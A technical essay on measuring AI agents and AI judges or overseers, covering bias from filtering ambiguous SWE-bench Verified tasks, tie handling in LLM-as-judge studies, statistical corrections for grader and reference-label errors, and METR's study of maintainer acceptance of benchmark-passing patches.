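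Evaluators who only want to rank agents can filter out ambiguous tasks without changing the ranking if every agent scores the same number of points lower on those tasks than on clear ones, because filtering then raises all scores equally. If the drops differ, the ranking can change. Suppose 30% of tasks are ambiguous, and one agent scores 90% on clear tasks and 50% on ambiguous ones, while another scores 86% and 70%. The first agent leads by 4 points after filtering, but the second leads by 81% to 78% on all tasks.

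The formula also works for an imprecise filter, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified, which discarded sound tasks along with ambiguous ones. In that case, $w$ is the share of tasks removed and $a$ is performance on those tasks.

### Long tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI reports that annotators expected 77.8% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench to take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and the other 22.2% to take longer. Only 45 of the 500 tasks (9%) in SWE-bench Verified are that long, even though OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could.

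These figures give a rough survival rate for each group. Of the 1,699 tasks that the annotators examined, about 377 were long and 1,322 were short. About 540 passed the screening. If "as many as possible" means that the final set includes every long task that passed, then 45 long tasks (12%) and roughly 495 short ones (37%) passed. The calculation also assumes that OpenAI used the same time estimates for both sets. If both groups had passed at the same rate, about 120 long tasks would have passed.

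Long tasks may have been removed more often because they have more requirements and tests, which gives three annotators, each with a veto, more to object to. If long tasks had twice as many places for a fault as short ones, and faults were independent, a survival rate of 37% for short tasks would imply 14% for long ones. The time estimates could also reflect how vague the task descriptions were. OpenAI told annotators to assume the task had no problems when estimating the time, but this is hard to do when the description leaves the goal unclear.

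The same pattern appears in Aggarwal and Hu's search for overly strict tests. Their models flagged 13% of the tasks that would take under 15 minutes, 25% of those that would take between 15 minutes and an hour, and 58% of those that would take over an hour. Removing every flagged task would leave 383 tasks, of which 19 (5%) would take over an hour.

This matters to anyone who uses the score to measure how well agents do extended work. More than 20% of the benchmark's original tasks were in that range, and a second round of cleaning would bring that share down to 5%.

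### OpenAI's check within difficulty bands

OpenAI said it wanted SWE-bench Verified to represent a model's capability faithfully at any level of difficulty. To check whether the new set was just easier, it compared scores within each time band, averaging the results of several open-source agent programs that all used GPT-4o. If the new set had differed only in having a larger share of short tasks, the average within each band would have stayed the same. That is roughly what happened with SWE-bench Lite, an earlier subset that its makers had deliberately made easier. With SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, which OpenAI took as consistent with having removed impossible tasks from every band.

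The check rules out the simplest explanation, that the whole increase came from the shift towards short tasks. It can't show that the removed tasks were impossible, because removing hard but fair tasks would also raise the score within a band.

In a made-up band of 100 tasks, an agent solves 20 of 40 clear tasks, 6 of 30 tasks that need some interpretation but have fair tests, and none of the other 30, which nobody could pass. Its score is 26%. Removing only the impossible tasks raises the score to 37%, and also removing the tasks that need interpretation raises it to 50%. Both filters would pass OpenAI's check, but the second hides the agent's weakness on tasks that need interpretation.

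The time estimate doesn't separate these cases, since it assumes an engineer who can work out the solution. Two tasks in the same band can take equally long to carry out but differ a good deal in how hard it is to see what the user wants. OpenAI also had the least data on the long tasks. With 45 tasks, solving one more raises the score by more than two percentage points.

### What GPT-4o scored on the removed tasks

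The best of these agent programs solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The two scores imply a third, for the tasks that OpenAI removed. The kept tasks made up 31.7% of the sample, so at 33.2% they account for 10.5 of the 16 points. The other 5.5 points must come from the remaining 68.3%:

$$\frac{16-0.317\times 33.2}{0.683}\approx 8\%.$$

If every removed task had been impossible, this would be zero, and the agent would have scored 10.5% on the original benchmark.

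The 8% is rough, partly because the 16% is a score on the whole benchmark, while the removal rate comes from a random sample of it. The final 500 tasks also leave out a few that weren't removed as flawed, and OpenAI ran each program only once, with default or documented settings. An error of four points in the 33.2%, which chance alone could produce with 500 tasks, would move the 8% by about two points. A pass also doesn't prove that a task was fair, because a program can pass when the tests are lax or when it remembers the solution.

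The figure can still give a rough estimate of how many sound tasks were lost. If the agent solved the sound removed tasks at the same rate as the kept tasks, and never passed a faulty one, then about a quarter of the removed tasks were sound (8 divided by 33.2). The share would be larger if the sound tasks that were removed were harder than those that were kept, and smaller if some of the passes came from memorized solutions or lax tests.

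### Bad grading or weak performance

An agent can score low on the removed tasks because it did poor work or because the tests rejected good work. Selection bias is a concern only when the work was poor, since tests that reject good work are a reason to filter the tasks out.

Aggarwal and Hu provide enough data to estimate both. Their models flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. Removing the flagged tasks would raise the average score from about 74% to 88%, an increase of 13 points when calculated from unrounded scores.

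If every solution that failed the original tests but passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened ones was correct, the average submission should have received credit for another 44 tasks. It would then have solved about 69% of the flagged tasks and about 83% of all 500. The filtered score of 88% would still be more than 4 points too high.

The selection bias from removing these tasks is probably between 4 and 13 points. The lower figure is generous to the agents because some of the 44 extra solutions it counts as correct are probably wrong. But some correct solutions may have failed even the looser tests, and the model that loosened the tests left them unchanged for 15 of the flagged tasks. Bad grading could explain most of the apparently poor performance on flagged tasks, but probably not all of it.

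### Ties in comparisons by judges

The same effect appears in an early, well-known study of overseers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could stand in for people who compare two chatbots' answers. For MT-Bench, six models answered 80 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up. Fifty-eight people, most of them graduate students, judged pairs of answers and could declare a tie. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it preferred a different answer the second time, its verdict counted as a tie.

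On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 66% of the time. When the researchers excluded comparisons that either judge had called a tie, agreement rose to 85%. Agreement between two human judges also rose, from 63% to 81%. The abstract's claim of over 80% agreement, "the same level of agreement between humans", is based on the results without ties.

Leaving out ties removed 36% of the comparisons. Based on the vote counts, GPT-4 and the human judge both called a tie in about 32% of those. In the rest, one picked a winner and the other called a tie.

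Leaving out ties also raises chance agreement, because two judges who vote at random agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Measured as the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, GPT-4's result still rises from 49% to 70%. This 21-point increase is slightly larger than the 19-point increase in the raw figures, so higher chance agreement doesn't explain the raw increase.

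The removal also depends on the judge's own behaviour. A judge that calls a tie whenever it is unsure, or that keeps changing its mind when the answers swap places, gets its hardest comparisons left out. The effect is visible in a second dataset, about 3,000 votes from visitors to the Chatbot Arena website:

| Judge | Agreement with people, ties included | Agreement, ties left out | Comparisons that remain |
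|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

The three judges look nearly the same when ties are left out, but GPT-4 is 10 points ahead when ties are included. Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 gave a firm verdict much more often, which matters to anyone who needs a verdict on every comparison.

Some newer judges hardly ever call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called one on only 4.25% of single-turn queries. It was given each pair of answers once, in random order. When both GPT-4.1 and the human voter chose a winner, they agreed 2,298 times and disagreed 1,102 times, an agreement rate of 68%. This can't be compared directly with the 87% for GPT-4 because the models and questions were different. But a judge that has to choose a winner will get some close comparisons wrong that the 2023 procedure would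 have set aside as ties.

### Hard items are often the contested ones

In most of the relevant data, people disagree more about items that are harder for machines, so filtering out ambiguous items tends to remove hard ones. Filtering would do little harm if ambiguity were unrelated to difficulty.

Zheng and colleagues found that, excluding ties, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different win rates. Developers usually want to compare models that perform similarly.

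In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two people and two language models marked answers as right or wrong. When the models disagreed, the people also disagreed 27% of the time, which was 8.4 times the rate when the models agreed (about 3%).

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, removed easy items instead of ambiguous ones. Their procedure repeatedly trains simple classifiers on a language model's internal representations and drops the items that most of the classifiers get right. They applied it with 18 models to four datasets. In two of these, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and five people had labelled each item.

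Filtering with a stronger model left items on which annotators had agreed less. The items dropped in the first round had high agreement throughout. Most of the 18 models scored between 80% and 90% on one of these datasets before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Anyone who filters by disagreement has the same problem, because removing contested items gets rid of bad labels and open questions but also many hard items that have a right answer.

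The mix varies between datasets, and sometimes bad labels dominate. In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) built a test for overseers of customer-service agents. They had the same model carry out a task twice, with instructions to behave better in one run than in the other, and labelled the run with the better instructions as the better run. They then had two small language models compare the runs, and discarded any pair on which either model disagreed with the label.

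Six people checked 150 of the pairs, with three people judging each pair. The label matched the majority's preference on 73.3% of these pairs before filtering and on 84.6% of the 104 that remained afterwards. Of the 36 pairs that the first model rejected, the majority agreed with the label on only 14. An overseer with good judgement would have lost marks on most of those 36 pairs, so removing them makes its score more accurate.

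The filter keeps only pairs that two small models judged correctly, and Chang and colleagues then used such pairs to score 25 models as overseers. Those scores probably overstate how well the overseers would do on pairs where the difference in quality is real but hard to see. However, people were on average only 0.02 points more confident about the surviving pairs than about the full set, on a scale from 0 to 2, which suggests that the effect is small.

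### Removed tasks as missing data

Evaluators who don't know how a system did on the removed tasks can treat its results there as missing data and work out the best and worst cases. At worst, the system fails all of them. At best, it passes all of them. The population score must therefore satisfy

$$(1-w)c\;\le\;S\;\le\;(1-w)c+w.$$

If 30% of tasks are removed and the score on the remaining clear tasks is $c = 90\%$, the score on the full set lies between 63% and 93%. The width of this range always equals the share of tasks removed. Adding more clear tasks makes $c$ more precise but does not narrow the range.

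The screening removed 68.3% of the tasks in the original SWE-bench, and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the rest. From these figures alone, its score on the original benchmark could be anywhere from 10.5%, if it failed every removed task, to 78.8%, if it solved them all. Its actual score was 16%, near the bottom of that range, but that score includes the bad grading. A fair score on the removed tasks would be higher by an unknown amount.

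An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that the overseer in the example does no better on ambiguous tasks than on clear ones, and no worse than a coin toss. The overseer's population score is then between 78% and 90%. Either assumption could be wrong. An overseer that accepts everything it is unsure about will do worse than a coin toss if most of the unclear work is bad. If many of the ambiguous tasks are open questions, an overseer may do better on them than on the clear ones.

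Checking some of the removed tasks would be better. If a careful panel reviews a random 10 of the 30 and accepts the overseer's verdict on 8, the best estimate for the population score is 87%. Even with such a small sample, the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 91%, less than half as wide as the range without review.

### Reweighting the tasks that remain

If the filter removed more of one type of task than another, evaluators can give the survivors of that type more weight. They sort the kept tasks into groups, by length or subject for instance, and calculate

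$$\hat S=\sum_g \pi_g\,c_g,$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of group $g$ in the target population and $c_g$ is the system's score on the kept tasks in that group.

Aggarwal and Hu report solve rates by task length, so we can try this on SWE-bench Verified. The top 30 submissions solved on average about 78% of the tasks that would take under an hour and 38% of the longer ones. Long tasks make up 9% of Verified, which gives an overall average of 74%. If they made up 22.2%, as in the original benchmark, the average would be 69%. That figure is also less precise, because each of the 45 long tasks counts about two and a half times as much.

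Reweighting works only if the kept tasks in each group are like the ones removed from it. OpenAI's check within difficulty bands can't confirm this assumption, and Aggarwal and Hu's figures suggest that it fails. The average score on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks was 74%, or 83% with full credit for solutions that passed the looser tests. Removing the 117 flagged tasks raises the average to 88%, and reweighting the rest to restore the original proportions of the three time bands lowers it only to 87%. The correction is small because agents did much worse on flagged tasks than on unflagged ones of the same length. The gap was more than 50 points in each band, although bad grading accounts for much of it.

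Grouping by a feature closer to the cause of the ambiguity should work better if enough tasks with that feature remain after removal. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024), a study of software that detects pedestrians in street images, illustrates the risk that too few will. The researchers used a model to estimate how much annotators would disagree about whether each figure was a person. Removing the most ambiguous figures from the test set improved the detector's results on every measure. But it also removed a disproportionate number of people who were partly hidden behind something, and a car has to detect those people too.

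An evaluator could give more weight to the hidden pedestrians that remain, but those are the ones annotators could still recognise. If the filter had removed every heavily hidden pedestrian, that group would have no score to weight. Similarly, if the filter removes every task where an agent has to work out what the user meant, weighting the clear tasks differently won't show how well the agent does this. The evaluator has to go back to the removed tasks or collect new ones.

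## Correcting a score for errors in the reference answers

An evaluator who keeps every task avoids selection bias but also keeps the grader's mistakes. If each task has one right answer and the evaluator knows how often the grader gets it wrong, some algebra can remove the effect of those mistakes from the total score. It can't show which individual grades were wrong. (Tasks with several acceptable answers need a different scoring rule.)

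### From the observed pass rate to the true one

For a grader that either accepts or rejects work, sensitivity ($q_1$) is the probability of accepting correct work, and specificity ($q_0$) is the probability of rejecting incorrect work. Overly strict tests have low sensitivity, and lax tests have low specificity.

If a share $\theta$ of an agent's work is correct, the grader accepts $q_1$ of that share and wrongly accepts $1-q_0$ of the rest. The observed pass rate is therefore

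$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta),$$

and solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

In the paper's main example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 40% of the time gets a raw score of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54%. The formula converts this back to (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 40%. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a raw score of 84%. The judge's errors raise the weaker model's score and lower the stronger model's, so a true gap of 50 points appears as 30. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out and the raw score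 is correct.

The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is Youden's $J$, the difference between how often the grader accepts correct work and how often it accepts incorrect work. A perfect grader has a $J$ of 1. When $J$ is 0, the grader accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. When $J$ is between 0 and 1, dividing by it restores the true gap between two models but also magnifies any error in the pass rate or in the two grader rates.

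### Calibration samples

Evaluators usually have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have marked. The sample must include both outputs that the grader accepted and outputs that it rejected, because rejected outputs alone aren't enough to estimate either rate.

The uncertainty in these estimates carries over into the corrected score. With $n$ test outputs, $m_1$ correct calibration outputs and $m_0$ incorrect ones, the variance is approximately

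$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

The first term comes from the test set and the other two from the calibration sample. With 1,000 test outputs and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the raw score for the model that is right 40% of the time has a 95% interval of about 51% to 57%, which excludes the true 40%. The corrected interval runs from 29% to 51%. Grading a million more outputs would narrow it only to about 30% to 50%, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

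Lee and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations with samples of this size. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy unless the judge's mistakes canceled out, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, with a tenth of the votes used for calibration, the corrected intervals were also reliable, but at 18 to 27 points wide they were too wide to separate models of similar quality.

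### When direct human labels are more precise

People could have used the labeling time to grade a random sample of 200 of the model's outputs directly. In the example, that gives an interval of about 33% to 47%, which is narrower than the corrected one and doesn't require a judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge is worth calibrating. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited outputs for free, both rates must be at least 85% when the model being evaluated is right half the time, and at least 89% when it is right 80% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier for judges.

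In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Using a judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even if evaluators could have chosen the ideal mix of correct and incorrect answers for calibration. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet calibrating it would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. That accuracy is only slightly higher than the 81% a judge would get by accepting every answer, since GPT-5.5 answers about 81% of these questions correctly, and such a judge would have a $J$ of zero.

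Evaluators don't have to choose between the two sources. PPI++, a version of a method called prediction-powered inference, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge to refine it:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{cal}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}}-\hat p_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of calibration outputs that people marked correct, and the two $\hat p$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the test and calibration outputs. If the judge passes more of the test outputs than of the calibration outputs, the estimate goes up. The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the judge is. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that $\lambda$ falls towards zero as $J$ does, so the estimate approaches the plain human average. The Rogan-Gladen estimator instead becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero, because it divides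 by $J$.

### An overseer scored against a fallible expert

The same algebra corrects an overseer's score for mistakes in the reference answers. Let $a$ be the overseer's true accuracy and $r$ the expert's reliability, the share of her verdicts that are right. Assume that she is equally reliable on good and bad work, and that her mistakes are unrelated to the overseer's. With only two possible verdicts, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

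$$A=ar+(1-a)(1-r),$$

which gives

$$a=\frac{A+r-1}{2r-1}.$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator with $r$ as both the sensitivity and the specificity. If the overseer agrees with the expert on 78% of tasks and the expert is right on 90%, the overseer's accuracy is (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 85%.

The corrected score can exceed the expert's reliability. An overseer that agrees with this expert 86% of the time gets a corrected score of 95%. This matters for research on overseers that may eventually judge better than their experts. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) has the same goal and uses agreement between annotators to bound the probability that a model outperforms the average annotator.

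The corrected accuracy depends heavily on $r$. With agreement still at 78%, an $r$ of 85% gives an accuracy of 90%, and an $r$ of 95% gives 81%. The best way to estimate $r$ is to have a careful panel recheck a random sample of the expert's verdicts. An easier way is to measure how often two experts agree. If they are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, they agree on $r^2+(1-r)^2$ of the tasks. In the study of phone-operating agents, pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs on average, so under these assumptions each student would be right about 94% of the time.

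This shortcut overestimates $r$ if the experts share misconceptions, because they will agree on wrong verdicts. It underestimates $r$ if some tasks have no single right verdict, because it counts legitimate differences of opinion as mistakes. The correction would then give the overseer too much credit.

### When the overseer and the expert share mistakes

The correction depends mainly on the assumption that a classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the reference labels. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows this with reference labels that are right 90% of the time. A perfect classifier agrees with these labels 90% of the time, but so does a classifier that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every mistake in the labels and makes an equal number of other mistakes.

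If we know only $A$ and $r$, the overseer's accuracy can be anywhere from $A-(1-r)$ to $A+(1-r)$. With 78% agreement and a 90% reliable expert, that range is 68% to 88%. The corrected figure of 85% is near the top.

To see what shared mistakes do to the correction, take 1,000 tasks on which the expert is wrong about 100 and the overseer about 150. The overseer's true accuracy is 85% in every row:

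| Tasks that both get wrong | Agreement | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (as expected if unrelated) | 78% | 85% |
| 50 | 85% | 94% |
| 70 | 89% | 99% |
| 100 | 95% | 106% |

With 50 shared mistakes, the raw agreement is correct by coincidence, and the correction adds nearly nine points of error. With 70, the raw agreement is already four points too high, and the correction adds another ten. The corrected score in the last row is impossible, which is at least a sign that an assumption is wrong. This happens whenever an overseer agrees with the expert more often than the expert is right. Shared mistakes can cause it, but so could an underestimate of $r$ or chance in a small sample.

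The expert and the overseer can make the same mistakes just because they find the same tasks hard, even if neither copies the other. Suppose both are always right on the easy half of a benchmark, while on the hard half the expert is right 80% of the time and the overseer 70%. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 85%. If their mistakes within the hard half are unrelated, they agree on 81% of all tasks, and the correction still overestimates the overseer's accuracy, at 89%. Correcting each half separately and then averaging gives the right answer, 85%, but the evaluator has to know which tasks are hard and how reliable the expert is on them.

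Model judges do tend to fail on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ is the average correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are worth about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different companies. In up to 28% of all the comparisons the researchers made, one system looked significantly better if they ignored shared errors, but not once they allowed for them.

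In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, and all nine judges were marked wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these 51 items may have wrong reference answers, since Guo found that wrong labels were common among images on which every classifier was marked wrong. Wrong reference answers would inflate the measured correlation.

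These figures compare models with each other, so they apply most directly when a model supplies the reference answers. Models can also share mistakes with human labellers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. On the mislabelled images they could correct, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. The larger models had apparently learned the labellers' systematic mistakes.

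### Rechecking agreements as well as disagreements

Having a panel recheck only the tasks on which the overseer and the expert disagree misses the mistakes they share. In the row with 70 shared mistakes, they disagree on 110 tasks, and the overseer is right on 30 of those. Adding these 30 to the 890 agreements gives an accuracy of 92%, which is seven points too high because the 70 shared mistakes still count as correct. Medical researchers call this kind of rechecking discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests without a perfect reference, notes that it produces biased estimates and is typically not recommended.

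Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well removes the bias. If the panel reviews 200 of the 890, it should find about 16 shared mistakes, which suggests about 70 across all 890. Subtracting those lowers the estimate from 92% to 85%, give or take about three points. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a general version in which the evaluator can recheck disagreements more often than agreements, provided that every task has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The method relies on the panel being right, but it needs no assumptions about how the original mistakes are related.

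### Error rates that differ between models

Calibration samples are expensive, so evaluators would like to reuse one for every model they test. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimator allows this even when the models differ in accuracy, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. PPI++ generally needs a new calibration sample for each model.

A grader's error rates can depend on which agent it grades. For example, hidden tests might accept 5% of incorrect solutions from any agent, but only 80% of one agent's correct solutions, rejecting the rest over details missing from the task description. A second agent memorised those details in training, so the tests accept all its correct solutions. If both agents actually solve 60% of the tasks, their raw scores are 50% and 62%. Correcting both scores using the first agent's error rates gives 60% and 76%, which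 widens the second agent's false lead from 12 points to 16.

Fiedler found a more extreme case in real data. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where the answer key gives their true accuracies. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

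| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, one calibration for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with a shared calibration made a wrong conclusion much worse, and the interval did not reveal the problem. Separate calibrations avoided the false confidence but produced an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead, and its interval also missed the true value.

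On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ for each model, with intervals, along with the difference in $J$. A large difference is a good reason to reject a shared calibration, but the mathematics result shows that a shared calibration can mislead even when the difference is small.

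PPI++ also has a weakness. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the share of correct work differs between the calibration sample and the test set, which might happen when the calibration tasks are older or easier. The Rogan-Gladen estimator stays unbiased in that case. Drawing the calibration sample at random from each model's own test outputs avoids both problems but requires more human labels.

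### Estimating accuracy without trusted labels

With three or more graders, the pattern of agreement can reveal how accurate each one is even if nobody knows the right answers. If graders $a$ and $b$ make unrelated mistakes and are each equally reliable on good and bad work, the agreement formula can be rewritten as

$$2A_{ab}-1=(2a-1)(2b-1).$$

A third grader, $c$, adds two more equations of this kind, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. For the first grader,

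$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{(2A_{ab}-1)(2A_{ac}-1)}{2A_{bc}-1}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ agree on 74% of tasks, $a$ and $c$ on 66%, and $b$ and $c$ on 62%, their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. The same agreement rates also fit accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, since graders who are usually wrong agree often too. The evaluator therefore has to assume that the graders do better than chance.

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method that estimates how common each true answer is and how often each grader gives each verdict for each true answer. The method is a latent class model, which treats the true answer as an unobserved category that explains the observed verdicts. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) explains, it assumes that the graders' verdicts are independent once the true answer is fixed. That study uses the majority vote to choose between the two mirror-image solutions.

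Shared mistakes distort this correction as much as they distort the overseer correction. If the first two graders in the example share enough mistakes to agree on 84% of tasks instead of 74%, with everything else unchanged, the formula gives accuracies of 98%, 86% and 67% for the three graders. It overestimates the accuracy of the two graders that share mistakes and underestimates that of the independent one.

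Asking one model the same question several times is a poor substitute for independent graders. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten verdicts per item for every combination of seven models, three prompts and two sets of items. On one set, where half the answers were correct, ten verdicts from the same model carried only as much information as one or two independent ones.

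They then fitted a latent class model that assumed independence. Compared with error rates calculated from human labels, it underestimated the judges' total error in all 42 combinations. Its 95% intervals for how often a judge accepted wrong answers never contained the value from the human labels. We'd expect this when a judge repeats itself, because ten identical wrong verdicts look like strong evidence for the wrong answer.

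The improved model adds a parameter for the correlation between verdicts on the same item, and it generally needs at least five verdicts per item instead of three. On the balanced set, its intervals for the share of correct answers and for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels 90% of the time. The model works well only when the judge accepts correct answers much more often than incorrect ones. For weaker judges, adding some human labels improves the estimated share of correct answers but doesn't help identify which answers are correct.

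*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of accuracies that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, including sets where the judges' errors are correlated, so it doesn't need to assume that their errors are independent. The result is a range of possible accuracies, whereas Dawid and Skene's method gives a single estimate.

### The cost in precision

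Correcting an overseer's score for a fallible expert divides by $2r-1$, so it multiplies the variance by

$$\frac{1}{(2r-1)^2}.$$

If the expert is right 90% of the time, correcting the score multiplies its variance by about 1.56, which is equivalent to losing 36 of every 100 tasks. If the expert is right 75% of the time, the variance is multiplied by 4, which is equivalent to losing 75 of every 100. Removing 30% of the tasks multiplies the variance by 1/0.7, or about 1.43, if the overseer's score is otherwise similar. The two approaches increase the variance by the same amount when the expert is right about 92% of the time.

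This comparison assumes that the evaluator knows $r$ exactly. Suppose an overseer agrees with the expert on 78% of 500 tasks. If $r$ is known to be 90%, the overseer's corrected accuracy is 85%, plus or minus 4.5 points. If the 90% is instead an estimate from a panel that rechecked a separate random sample of 100 expert verdicts, the margin grows to about 7 points, and the corrected accuracy has 3.6 times the variance of the raw agreement. More tasks won't help much unless the panel also rechecks more verdicts.

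A correction can therefore add more error than it removes. Fiedler cites earlier work on disease testing in which corrected estimates were sometimes further from the truth, on average, than raw ones. This is most likely when the calibration sample is small, the grader is weak, or the raw score is already near the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel.

Better reference answers reduce the bias in the raw score and the variance added by correcting it. If three experts who are each right 90% of the time make unrelated mistakes, their majority verdict is right 97.2% of the time. An overseer with a true accuracy of 85% would agree with that majority on 83% of tasks, so the raw score would be only two points too low, and correcting it would multiply the variance by 1.12. However, using three experts takes three times as much expert work, and a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the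 experts share.

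## Expressing a score relative to human work judged the same way

Correcting a score for known error rates usually requires a panel to recheck the grader's verdicts. If graders err mainly by being too strict, evaluators have a cheaper option. They mix in some human work that has already proved acceptable, see how much of it the same graders accept, and divide the AI's acceptance rate by the human one:

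$$\hat\theta=\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_{\text{human}}}.$$

If the graders accept 34% of the AI's work and 68% of the human work, the adjusted score is 50%. The method suits standards that nobody can write down in full, such as whether code is good enough to add to a project.

### METR's study of maintainers

The main example for coding agents is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. METR wanted to know whether patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests would satisfy a project's maintainers, who review proposed changes (pull requests) and either merge them into the main code or ask for revisions.

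METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5). Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and METR used the other 31 for a separate check. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

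The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, the developers' own fixes for a random half of the tasks. The projects had merged all 47. METR didn't reveal who wrote each patch, though it told the maintainers that some came from humans and that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, since it hadn't prompted the agents to write any. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had progressed towards being mergeable.

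Reviewers accepted about 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Test scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passes the tests.

| Test scores compared with maintainer acceptance | Raw | Relative to human patches |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap (percentage points) | 34.9 (standard error 2.2) | 24.2 (standard error 2.7) |
| Difference in yearly improvement (points per year) | 15.5 (standard error 4.6) | 9.6 (standard error 5.5) |

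The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks on average, and that the maintainers accepted patches for about 23%. Dividing the 23% by 0.68 raises it to 33%. By this adjustment, the maintainers' strictness explains about 11 of the 35 points between the two rates, but not the other 24.

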